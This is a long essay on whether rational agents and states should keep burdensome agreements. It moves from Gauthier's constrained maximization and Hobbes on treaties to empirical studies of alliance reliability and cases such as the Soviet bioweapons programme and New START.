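It can be rational to keep even a bad bargain. Gauthier imagines offering $100 for an object that the owner would have sold for $50. If the object is worth $100 to the buyer, he should pay, since he is no worse off than if he had made no offer. A seller would be unwise to deal with a buyer she expected to withdraw whenever he found he had offered too much. But a man who promises to meet someone, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break his promise if the meeting matters little.

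Gauthier's example of a threat that fails the test involves two farms on a lane. The farmer nearer the road has always shared the lane's upkeep with the neighbour beyond him. She proposes to stop paying, since he needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. He threatens to let it fall into ruin if she stops.

Suppose a usable lane is worth 10 a year to him and its upkeep costs 6. He gets 7 if they split the cost equally, 4 if he pays it all and 0 if nobody maintains the lane. She ignores his threat and stops paying. If he carries out the threat and leaves the lane unmaintained, he gets 0. If he had never made the threat, she would still have stopped paying, and he would have maintained the lane alone and got 4. Carrying out the threat would leave him worse off than never having made it, so he should repair the lane. If he had known this beforehand, he could not have made the threat sincerely.

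### What the test allows

Gauthier argues that carrying out a failed threat can be rational if it is part of a policy that benefits the person overall. Suppose a landowner with ten such lanes adopts a policy of making this threat and carrying it out if a neighbour refuses. Nine neighbours give in, which gains him 3 on each lane, and one refuses, which costs him 4. He is 23 better off than without the policy, so he should carry out the threat against the one who refused. If carrying it out would cost him 40, he would be 13 worse off and should not do it. For the same reason, Gauthier denies that a rational person could sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the person making it if it failed.

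The test also handles two of the earlier counterexamples better than the original inference did. You can press Carlsmith's button while intending to leave your hair alone, so tearing it out is not part of your plan. The man with the robber can likewise take the drug without intending to burn his manuscripts. But if the castaway had a policy of ignoring threats, by Gauthier's test he should still keep the coconut, because the policy once saved his life and he has done better with it than without it, even if he dies today.

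Risky promises create a different difficulty. In Gauthier's example, you get 5 if your neighbour does not help you. If he helps and you return the help, you have a four-in-five chance of getting 8 and a one-in-five chance of getting 0. Your average is 6.4, so the exchange is worth making. Your neighbour gets 10 if you return his help, 0 if you do not and 9 if he never helps you. If you would return his help only when you are lucky, he can expect only 8, so he will not help unless you promise to return it whatever happens. But if you are unlucky, keeping the promise would leave you with 0, less than the 5 you would have had without his help, and under the test you would not have to keep it. Because you know this, you cannot sincerely make the promise.

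A general policy of making such promises could solve this problem if the policy benefits a party overall. Otherwise, the test lets a party leave any agreement that has made it worse off than it would have been without one, as a state might be if its rival used a pact to pull ahead.

Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin, because being ill with a million dollars is better than being well without it. It would be worth spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into your mouth at the appointed hour, if the billionaire accepted that as proof of your intention. Deciding to drink it would get you the same money without the bad night. Gauthier thinks it would be mad not to be the kind of person who would drink.

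Gauthier's opponent agrees that it would be good to be the kind of person who would drink the toxin, but still sees no reason to drink it. They disagree about what makes an act rational. The opponent judges an act by whether it serves the agent's aims from that moment on. On this view, a useful habit of deliberation can lead to irrational acts, just as a useful belief can be false. Gauthier denies that acts have a standard independent of the deliberation behind them. He counts a way of deliberating as rational if using it best serves the agent's aims, including by making sincere promises possible, and an act as rational if such deliberation supports it.

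This is more careful than his original argument, which began from the ordinary self-interest theory and claimed that we would benefit from believing a different one. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection to that argument. If the ordinary theory is true, the new one is false, because they contradict each other. If the ordinary theory is false, it does not matter what we should believe according to it. Parfit adds that a demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. People could then benefit from holding this belief even though it would still be false.

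In 1994 Gauthier conceded that his opponent's position is not formally inconsistent. He claimed only that his own account was better because rational deliberation defeats itself less often under it. Some self-defeat remains, since his rational agent cannot make an apocalyptic threat even when making one would have saved her. Parfit does not accept that this kind of self-defeat counts against a theory. Because someone can reward irrationality, he thinks any good theory should allow that being irrational is sometimes better for the agent.

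### From maximizing to Pareto-optimizing

In "Twenty-Five On" (2013), Gauthier stopped describing his rational agents as maximizers. In his late essays, collected in *Rational Deliberation*, he calls the orthodox theory of rational choice "mistaken" and proposes replacing it with a theory based on cooperation and Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Mutual breaking in the prisoner's dilemma is not Pareto-optimal, because both parties would do better if both kept the agreement. Gauthier now thought a group could not rationally settle for less than each member could get by acting together.

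The farmer can therefore help for the sake of the fair outcome he and his neighbour can reach together, provided that she does her part too, without having to appeal to the advantages of having been trustworthy. But the outcome in which he breaks his word and she keeps hers is also Pareto-optimal, since any change that benefits her would make him worse off. Gauthier needs his fairness requirement to rule it out.

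The philosopher Michael Moehler charges that Gauthier has built morality into his account of rationality, and the role of fairness in that account supports him. Gauthier can reply that he still appeals to each person's benefit, since everyone does better in a population of Pareto-optimizers than in a population of maximizers. But the Foole never disputed this. He asked why he should keep his own part of the agreement when he can get 3 by breaking it and only 2 by keeping it, and he will not accept as neutral a definition of rationality that excludes the 3 because it is unfair. Gauthier's 2013 theory may well describe reasonable people better than his earlier one did, but it assumes something he had originally hoped to prove.

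### Agreements that nobody made

The farmer actually made a promise, whereas Gauthier's morality consists of the terms people would have agreed to in a fair bargain that never took place. Carlsmith asks why a hypothetical agreement should bind anyone. Even if you should act on a disposition that you rationally acquired, it does not follow that you should act on one that you would have acquired in other circumstances. If you had foolishly refused to press the button, and so got no money, you would have no reason to tear out your hair. Almost any disposition would be worth acquiring if the offer were good enough, so a principle that you should act on dispositions you would have acquired would bind people to countless absurd acts.

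Gauthier therefore has to explain why his imaginary bargain matters and the others do not. In 2013 he answered that although we cannot hold the bargain, following its terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This appeals to people who want to live in such an association, but Carlsmith doubts that it gives a purely self-interested person a reason to accept a loss. He compares the problem with one in updateless decision theory, according to which an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned about its own situation. Supporters of that theory have to say how far back to go, just as Gauthier has to justify going back to a bargain that never happened.

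Carlsmith sees a practical case for something like Gauthier's view. If people who think this way can recognise each other, they can adopt roughly the terms they would have reached by bargaining, without haggling or conflict. That gives them a reason to let the imagined bargain guide how they deal with each other, but it does not show that the terms bind someone who never accepted them. This objection does not apply when parties to a signed agreement ask whether to keep it, unless one of them refuses to keep it because a hypothetical bargain would have produced fairer terms.

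### What remains of the inference

Gauthier can no longer say that it is rational to act on every disposition worth having. He still has a good argument about actual, sincere promises that leave the promisor better off than no promise would have. If the farmer knows beforehand that once his corn is in he will reconsider whether to help, he cannot honestly make the promise that gets him help. This is a strong reason to be someone who does not reconsider. It is also a reason to help today only if we judge acts by the deliberation that made the exchange possible rather than by their own results, and Gauthier did not show that the Foole has to judge them that way.

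Even if Gauthier had shown that the farmer has a reason to return his neighbour's help, that reason would not be a duty to the neighbour. In a 1994 paper, Gauthier gave the same reason for returning the help as for drinking the toxin, because each is part of a course of action that makes your own life go better. Yet the billionaire has no stake in whether you drink the toxin, and you would not wrong him by pouring it away after he had paid you. Gauthier deliberately left the morality of promising out of that paper. His account implies that a farmer who stays at home has deliberated badly about his own life, but it does not explain why the neighbour, who has given him a day's work for nothing, is entitled to complain.

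## Do agreements bind states that have no power above them?

Hobbes thought that kings always live in a state of nature with one another, though he did not believe that the whole world had ever lived in one. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, he describes sovereigns "in the state and posture of Gladiators," with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. He counts this as war even when nobody is fighting, because a war lasts as long as the parties are plainly willing to fight. He adds that nothing in such a war is unjust and that force and fraud are its virtues.

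This seems to leave no room for binding treaties, yet Hobbes says elsewhere in the book that some treaties do bind. As Evrigenis points out in *Early Modern Political Economy of Security*, Hobbes wrote only a few lines about international relations, so readers have to piece his view together from several chapters.

### Treaties made from fear

In chapter 14, Hobbes says that suspicion voids an unperformed covenant only if it has a new cause, such as a later sign that the other party does not mean to perform. What a party already knew when it promised does not excuse it. Just as a prisoner must pay the ransom he promised out of fear, a weaker prince who accepts a disadvantageous peace because he fears a stronger one must keep it, unless "some new, and just cause of feare" arises.

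Suppose the weaker prince has promised a yearly tribute to an invader, who then takes his army home. The prince cannot stop paying just because he made the promise out of fear, since he has received the peace he wanted in return. But if the invader's army returns to the border, the prince has a new reason for fear and may prepare for war.

Hobbes applies the same rule to alliances in chapter 22, *Of Systems Subject, Politicall, and Private*. Subjects who form leagues among themselves usually act unlawfully, since they have a sovereign to protect them. Leagues between commonwealths are lawful, and "profitable for the time they last," because no sovereign above the commonwealths protects them. A league stays valid until one member has just cause to distrust another.

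For Hobbes, a treaty obliges a state until the state has a new and good reason to distrust the other party. The chance of a profit is not such a reason, so a king who learns that his ally has left a fort unguarded is still obliged to leave it alone. Hobbes also says that nothing is unjust in a state of war. This is consistent with treaties being binding if he means only parties who have made no covenant with each other, since he defines injustice as not performing a covenant.

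The rule restrains a king less than it seems to, because people in a state of nature judge for themselves whether their fears are just. According to chapter 30, *Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative*, the law of nature also obliges a sovereign to secure his people's safety, and he answers for this only to God. A king who wants to leave a treaty will probably find something to fear in his neighbour, and nobody has the authority to overrule him.

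### Why states can manage with fewer allies

Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on the claim that nobody can survive without confederates, which is less true of states than of persons. Some readers still think the reply applies to states as it stands. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* takes it to show that there is ample room for covenants in a world without a common sovereign.

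In Hobbes's state of nature, even the strongest man is in danger, since the weakest can kill him by a secret plot or with the help of others. *Order and Justice on an International Scale* (Rolf 2013) collects several reasons why states are safer. The international relations scholar Hedley Bull observed that one sudden act can kill a person, whereas a defeated state usually survives and can recover. The philosopher Baruch Spinoza noted that every man must sleep, and that illness and old age weaken him. In a state, some citizens can keep watch while others sleep. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel added that states can supply most of their own needs, though Hobbes thought that hardly any country produces everything it needs. Hobbes's own explanation is that kings protect their subjects' industry by staying armed, so hostility between them does not cause the misery it would cause between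 individuals.

A large state might therefore break a treaty, lose its allies and still be safe. In chapter 17, Hobbes says that how many confederates we need depends on the enemy we fear, and that we have enough when the enemy's advantage in numbers is too small to decide a war. A small state beside a large one may need allies as badly as any man in the state of nature. Poland's neighbours, for example, divided up its whole territory at the end of the eighteenth century. Hobbes's argument thus gives weak states a strong reason to keep their treaties, but it gives a weaker one to the great powers, whose breaches can do the most damage.

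### Spinoza and Hume on the word of princes

In his *Political Treatise* (1677), Spinoza held that a treaty lasts only as long as the fear of harm or hope of gain that led the parties to make it. Once either state loses that fear or hope, it can break the treaty without treachery, because each knew when it signed that the other would be free as soon as it had nothing to fear. In his view, a state that complains of deceit can blame only its own folly in trusting its safety to a ruler whose highest law is the welfare of his own country.

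Hobbes and Spinoza disagree about whether a weaker prince who agreed to pay tribute for peace out of fear must keep paying once he has rebuilt his army. Hobbes holds that he must, because losing his old fear does not release him from the peace, though a new fear can. Spinoza holds that he may stop paying as soon as he is no longer afraid. Spinoza's view grants states most of what the Foole claimed for individuals.

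His view makes it hard to see what one state gains from another's signature. If everyone knows that a treaty lasts only as long as the interest behind it, a state can learn little from the treaty about how its partner will act once that interest has gone. A treaty could still help two states that both want a border agree where it runs, but it could not reassure a state that has to scrap its weapons before its partner does.

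In the section of his *Treatise* on the laws of nations, Hume thought that princes have the same duties as private persons, including the duty to keep promises, but that their morality "has not the same force" and a smaller motive can justify a breach. He held that the duty to keep promises grows out of a common interest, which is weaker between states. People cannot live at all without dealing with one another, whereas states benefit from their dealings but can survive with fewer of them. The duty between states is therefore weaker too, and we should be more indulgent to a minister who deceives another government than to a gentleman who breaks his word.

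Hume thought that the practice of the world, rather than philosophy, would show how much weaker the duty is for states than for individuals. But his reasoning implies that the duty should become stronger as states depend more on each other. If two states could survive only by keeping an agreement, his reason for being more lenient with states that break their word would no longer apply to that agreement.

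### What nuclear weapons change

Gauthier argued in an appendix to *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969) that nuclear weapons bring states closer to the condition of Hobbes's individuals. Nuclear powers are equal in the respect that matters to Hobbes, because each can destroy the other whatever their size or wealth. They can no longer expect to recover from losing a war.

Other writers concluded that states now need a sovereign for the same reason individuals do, an argument Kavka examined in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987). According to Rolf, the political theorist Hans Morgenthau thought that no government could protect its citizens from an all-out atomic attack, and that governments should therefore hand their nuclear weapons to a common agency.

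Rolf also reports the main objection, raised by Marshall Cohen, that a nuclear state, unlike a murdered man, can strike back after an attack. Bull inferred that mutual deterrence had made life without a world government more tolerable. If he is right, nuclear powers would gain little security by giving up a great deal of sovereignty to a common authority. Rolf thinks European states followed something like Hobbes's path when they set up the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community after the Second World War, but he doubts that the rest of the world will do the same. He adds that deterrence does not work on terrorists who are willing to die and have no territory to lose, so even the strongest state may have reason to fear the weakest attacker.

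Nuclear weapons therefore strengthen one part of Hobbes's argument, because they make each power vulnerable and so give it a reason to want an agreement with its rival. But they also let each power defend itself through its own ability to retaliate, so it has less to fear from losing its confederates, which weakens another part of the argument. Its main prudential reason to keep an arms treaty is how its rival would respond to a breach. This is closer to the repeated game between two parties than to Hobbes's picture of a traitor whom everyone shuts out.

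### Do treaties add anything to interests?

In *The Promise of International Law*, Guzman (2006) describes the traditional approach to international law as assuming that states have a moral obligation to comply, or a preference for complying. The law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner reject this. In *A Theory of Customary International Law* (1999), they argue that no sense of moral or legal obligation leads states to follow customary rules, which arise from practice rather than from treaties.

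*The Limits of International Law* (2005) extends the argument to treaties. On its account, states that seem to be obeying a rule may be pursuing interests that happen to coincide, coordinating on a convenient arrangement, cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma or giving in to a stronger state. A treaty can help by stating what each side will count as cooperation. For example, two states that want to limit their navies need to know whether an armed merchant ship counts as a warship. But the treaty only records terms that suit the states' existing interests, and gives them no further reason to comply once those interests change.

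Treaties may still be useful. Posner and Sykes, in *Economic Foundations of International Law*, hold that without a world government, international law must be self-enforcing, so states have to believe that others will retaliate against a violation. Parisi and Ghei (2002), in *Role Of Reciprocity In International Law*, examine which games reciprocity can solve. It solves a prisoner's dilemma if each party always receives the treatment it gives. But it does not help a state downstream of a polluter, because that state cannot send the pollution back upstream.

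Ohlin (2010), in *Nash Equilibrium and International Law*, uses Gauthier's theory to answer the sceptics. He describes states as constrained maximizers that accept the limits of a normative system to gain the benefits of cooperation. He argues that rational agents choose a plan and stick to it instead of reconsidering it at every moment. A state that defects whenever it has the chance may end up with less than one that follows a strategy of constraint.

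Ohlin's last point is true of many states, but Goldsmith and Posner can accept it. If a state keeps a treaty because breaking it would leave the state worse off in the long run, it is a straightforward maximizer that takes a long view. Ohlin needs a case like that of the departing farmer, in which breaking the treaty would benefit the state more overall but compliance is still rational. He then has to defend the inference from a rational plan to a rational act. Gauthier himself later limited that inference to commitments that leave the agent no worse off than having made none.

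Neither side of this dispute establishes whether breaking a treaty wrongs the other party and gives it a right to complain. Goldsmith and Posner mainly explain why states comply, and Ohlin, like Gauthier, shows at most that a breach is irrational.

### Can a state have a disposition?

Gauthier was willing to treat nations as agents. Vorobej's *Gauthier on Deterrence* presents Gauthier's argument about nuclear retaliation as involving two nations, both rational utility-maximizers. But Gauthier's farmer is the same person when he makes a promise and when he has to keep it, whereas a government that signs a treaty may lose power long before the treaty becomes burdensome, and its successor may have campaigned against the treaty.

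Under the standard payoffs, a state gets 2 from a permanent disarmament treaty if every later government on the other side keeps it, 0 if any of them breaks it, and 1 without a treaty. A constrained maximizer will take part only if the chance that they all keep it is above one half. If each government is 90 per cent likely to keep the treaty, independently of the others, the chance that all of them will is about 53 per cent over six governments and 48 per cent over seven. The state should therefore refuse a treaty that has to last for seven governments, even though it would be right to trust any one of them on its own. The danger is smaller if the treaty brings benefits every year and the state can stop complying as soon as its partner does.

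States also have less choice of partners than individuals, who can deal mainly with people like themselves. A nuclear power that wants to limit its rival's weapons has to make an agreement with that rival, whether or not the rival is disposed to keep it.

Ohlin could reply that a state's plans do not depend on one leader's character. Legislatures pass laws to carry out treaties, ministries train officials to follow them, and courts may enforce them. These institutions can make a state more predictable than a person. But if a new government complies because a breach would mean a fight with its courts, the institutions have changed its incentives, and it could comply without being constrained in Gauthier's sense. The institutions support Ohlin's argument only if officials treat keeping treaties as a rule, to be followed even when they could safely break a treaty.

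Some officials surely do feel bound by agreements. Hockett (2006) complains that Goldsmith and Posner write about "black-boxy Scrooge-states" and ignore decades of work on how norms shape people's choices. van Aaken explores how far psychological findings about individuals carry over to international law, which lawyers had not done systematically. But experiments on promises give some reason for caution. In Vanberg's study, people were not significantly affected by a promise that someone else had made to their new partner. A new government is in much the same position when it inherits its predecessor's treaty. It may still feel bound if it thinks of the promise as the country's, but a theory of personal dispositions does not show that it will.

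Constrained maximization therefore fits some states some of the time, mainly those whose parties and officials agree that the country should keep its treaties. A treaty partner needs evidence that this consensus will survive an election or a coup, which is harder to get than evidence of what the present government intends.

### The law of treaties

In international law, a treaty binds the state, so a new government inherits its predecessor's treaties whether or not it would have signed them. Under article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under article 27, a party may not use its internal law to excuse a failure to perform.

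This legal obligation is a directed duty. The other parties can release a state by consent, as the neighbour released the roofer, but the duty does not lapse merely because the payoffs have changed. Article 26 cannot be the original source of the duty, since it is part of a treaty and binds states only if treaties already do. Lawyers usually answer that it records an older customary rule, *pacta sunt servanda*, that agreements must be kept. This will not satisfy Goldsmith and Posner, who deny that states follow custom out of a sense of obligation. They could accept that the law forbids a breach and still ask why a government should care.

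The Convention differs from Hobbes on coercion. Under article 52, a treaty is void if a party obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. The weaker prince would therefore not be bound by a peace treaty that an unlawful invader forced on him. But a state that lawfully defends itself can hold a defeated attacker to a peace treaty. Fear alone does not void a treaty. If two states sign a pact because both fear an accident, article 52 does not apply, since neither has coerced the other.

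Article 62 covers changed circumstances, and is much stricter than Spinoza. A state may rely on a change only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The change is fundamental, and the parties did not foresee it.
2. The circumstances that changed were an essential basis of the parties' consent.
3. The change radically transforms what the parties still have to do.

A state cannot use the article to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary, or rely on a change that it caused by its own breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that changed circumstances allowed it to leave a dam project with Slovakia. Hungary had cited the end of communism, the project's reduced profitability and new environmental knowledge. A state that merely finds a treaty more expensive than it expected is still bound.

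Arms treaties usually let states withdraw. Under article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests." It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain those events. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar clause requiring six months' notice.

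These clauses resemble Hobbes's rule that a new and just cause of fear releases a party, and they also leave each state to judge its own case. A treaty with such an exit can still constrain a state that would prefer not to comply, because the state has to announce its withdrawal. If A gives notice and B has time to respond, A loses B's compliance, just as it would after a breach that B could see. A state that is free to withdraw may therefore have good reason to stay, and while it remains a party it has a legal duty not to cheat in secret.

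This protection works only if the notice period gives B enough time to respond. If A could gain a decisive advantage within three months of giving notice, it could leave the treaty lawfully without having to worry about B's response.

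## What have states done when a treaty stopped paying?

A state that keeps an alliance may have to fight a war it could have stayed out of, so alliances are a hard test of whether states keep burdensome agreements. Political scientists' estimates of how often states keep their alliances range from about a quarter of the time to about three-quarters, largely because they counted in different ways.

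### Allies at war

The first statistical studies, in the 1980s, found that states honoured only 27 or 23 per cent of alliances, according to Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Those studies measured whether a state joined its ally's war. But some alliances only oblige the parties to stay neutral or to consult each other, so a state can stay out of its ally's war without breaking its promise.

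Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, therefore looked at what each treaty promised. For wars from 1816 to 1944, they checked whether the alliances of the states involved covered that kind of war and, if so, whether the ally did what it had promised. By this measure, alliances were reliable 74.5 per cent of the time.

Italy's conduct in the First World War shows why a treaty's terms matter. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed neutral in 1914, arguing that the treaty was defensive and that Austria had started the war. A count of broken alliances that ignored the terms would record this as a betrayal, perhaps wrongly. The next spring, after Britain, France and Russia had secretly promised it Austrian territory, Italy renounced the alliance and within weeks declared war on Austria. That decision fits the Foole's view that it is reasonable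 to break an agreement when doing so serves one's interests.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used the same approach for the years 1816 to 2003. Storm reports that they found a fulfilment rate of only 50 per cent, and about 41 per cent for defence pacts. Most of the drop comes from the later period. The Cato Institute's *Uncle Sucker* cites rates of 66 per cent before the Second World War and 22 per cent after it. The contrast is sharper for defence pacts. Storm counts 59 occasions before 1945 on which a war tested one, and 43 from 1945 onwards. Her percentages imply that allies kept their word on 36 of the 59 (61 per cent) and 6 of the 43 (14 per cent).

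The finding that modern allies fail six times in seven covers only alliances tested by war, so it can't be applied to modern alliances in general. War tested 53 per cent of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 per cent of those active since. An alliance that deters every attacker is never counted, and attackers have reason to pick on states whose allies look unreliable. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler similarly point out that alliances in peaceful surroundings are rarely tested.

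The coding rules also lower the later figures. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted an ally as having joined a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. In 1958, when mainland China shelled islands held by Taiwan, the American navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships and the islands held out, but Berkemeier and Fuhrmann recorded no fulfilled American commitment. Their data contain only five tests of American alliances after 1945, two of them from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which the United States had promised to defend. The data exclude the only time NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because the attackers were not a state.

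Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, collected updated data, tried several coding rules, and estimate that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. This is the newest estimate, and it falls between the others. They still find lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but trace the result for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

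Two-thirds is probably the best single figure, though it too leaves out some betrayals. France had promised to defend Czechoslovakia, but in 1938 it agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Czechoslovak borderlands. A count based on a list of wars misses this case because no war followed that autumn.

*International reputation and alliance portfolios* finds that states continue to sign alliances with partners known to be unreliable, but tend to do so in multilateral alliances, where one member's failure matters less. A bad reputation therefore gets a state worse terms but seldom leaves it without allies, whereas Hobbes expected confederates to shut out anyone who had betrayed them.

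### Signing what they already meant to do

Outside wartime, states seem to comply with most of their treaties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) questioned whether this shows much cooperation. They argued that states comply so often because they mostly sign shallow treaties, which require little change from what they would have done anyway. Complying with such a treaty takes little sacrifice, so nobody needs to punish a breach. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement, they argued, because the gain from cheating grows with the sacrifice.

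Comparing states that signed with states that did not raises a related problem. Suppose 50 governments already intend to keep their markets open and would do so 95 per cent of the time without a treaty, while another 50 would do so 60 per cent of the time. If only the first group signs a treaty on open markets and no government changes its behaviour, the treaty will appear to raise compliance by 35 percentage points even though it had no effect.

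Political scientists have debated this problem using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter. A government that accepts the article agrees not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions without the Fund's approval. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions than those that had not, even after she accounted for their economic circumstances.

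Jana von Stein (2005) replied that governments choose whether and when to accept a treaty's obligations, and that those that accept may already have the political will to comply. When she modelled acceptance and later behaviour together, allowing for unobserved influences on both, most of the apparent effect of acceptance on compliance disappeared. On her account, the treaty mainly screens for governments already inclined to comply and does little to constrain them.

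In the same year, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that a treaty can do both. They objected that von Stein's method depended on strong statistical assumptions. When they instead matched governments that had accepted the article with similar governments that had not, they found an effect close to Simmons's original one. But researchers can match governments only on what they can measure, and von Stein thought they had missed a government's resolve, which is hard to measure. The exchange leaves uncertain how much of the compliance the treaty caused.

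A treaty that only screens out governments unwilling to comply is still useful to the other parties, because a signature is then evidence of what a government intends. Gauthier's constrained maximizers need to know this about each other. But the signature is not evidence that the government will keep complying when its interests change.

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), the largest review of treaty effects, synthesised 224 studies and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. The team thought treaties with enforcement mechanisms were an exception.

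These results measure the effects of treaties, and a treaty can have no effect even when every state complies, if the states promised only what they were already going to do. The finding about enforcement fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues, but it is an average over very different agreements. To see what a particular government did when its incentives changed, we have to look at individual cases.

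### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and was one of the three governments that kept the official text. Soon afterwards it greatly enlarged its germ weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later said it had employed more than 30,000 people.

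Breaching the convention secretly was attractive from the start, and the payoffs had changed little since the signing. The convention provided for no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, so the Soviet Union did not have to give up anything to secure American disarmament. In the earlier table, it could get 3 instead of 2 with little risk of falling to 1. Advances in genetics then raised the military value of biological weapons research. Some Soviet officials also seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating, which would make the Soviet breach a defensive violation in Kavka's sense, though a mistaken one.

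In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year but did not restart its own biological weapons programme, and the Soviet work continued. Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

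The breach therefore stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years, and other states imposed no serious penalty even after it was exposed. The Soviet Union's heaviest losses were the money it spent and the people who died in Sverdlovsk. Gauthier's advice that nations should want violations to be detectable assumes that the victim will answer a violation in kind. The United States did not want these weapons again, so even good evidence of Soviet cheating might not have deterred it.

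### Japan and the naval ratio

The main naval powers agreed at Washington in 1922 to limit their battleships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 3. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan's naval planners thought they needed about 70 per cent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, and many officers regarded the ratio as an insult. But the treaties also protected Japan, since the United States could afford to outbuild it by far more than 5 to 3.

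The main change was in Japan's aims. After its army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan's government was intent on expanding in China and faced American opposition, so a fleet large enough to deter the United States became more valuable to it than peace at sea with low naval spending. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required by the Washington treaty. It walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and by the end of that year the limits no longer bound it. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old treaty allowed.

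Japan left the treaty openly and lawfully, although it had cheated a little by building heavy cruisers above the agreed tonnage and understating their weight. It would have struggled to hide a breach on the scale it now wanted, because a fleet takes years to build and other governments can count ships.

Leaving the naval treaty did Japan a great deal of harm. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 per cent, and Japanese planners could see that their position would get worse every year after 1941. This was one reason Japan attacked when it did. The withdrawal was only partly to blame, because the American expansion also had other causes, above all Germany's defeat of France. But Japan had given up a treaty that held a much richer rival to a ratio of 5 to 3, and it could not maintain even that ratio without the treaty.

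### Why the ozone treaty held

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Governments later tightened it from a partial cut to a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations has joined.

Compliance was never much of a sacrifice for the United States, the largest producer. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett cites official American estimates from 1988 that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. The estimated benefits, mainly from avoided skin cancers over more than a century, were about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. Even if those estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, the United States would have done better to make the cuts whatever anyone else did, so it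 was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

Poorer countries had less to gain and feared losing cheap refrigeration. The treaty gave them ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for their conversion to substitutes. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that refused to join, so they would lose suppliers and customers. Keeping the agreement became easier as substitutes became cheaper, whereas in most of the other cases in this section the temptation to break the treaty grew with time.

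There has been some cheating under the treaty. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. A team led by Matthew Rigby used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. Firms that used CFC-11 because it was cheap were probably responsible. The Chinese government denied large-scale production but tightened its inspections, and emissions soon fell sharply. The firms lost an illegal business, and China suffered some embarrassment but no trade sanctions.

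Scientists could detect this secret breach from hundreds of miles away because the gas stays in the air for decades. The government responsible for stopping it also had little to gain from letting it continue. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that states can arrange incentives so that almost all of them want to comply, but it is much weaker evidence of what they do when they cannot arrange such incentives.

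### New START from suspension to expiry

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of their weapons over its fifteen years and inspected each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases.

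After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, New START became less valuable to it. Russia was less willing to have American inspectors on its bases, and it could withhold cooperation from a country that was arming Ukraine. In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. Russia stopped the inspections and data exchanges (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026), but both sides said they were still observing the treaty's numerical limits.

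The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and notifications. Russia's main penalty within the treaty was therefore the loss of much of its information about American forces. The State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but said it could not be sure. If Russia did so, its declared breach of the inspection rules made its small, secret breach of the limit harder to prove.

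The limit more or less held for three years without inspections. A sense of obligation might explain that, but so might the expense of adding warheads and the likelihood that the other side would do the same.

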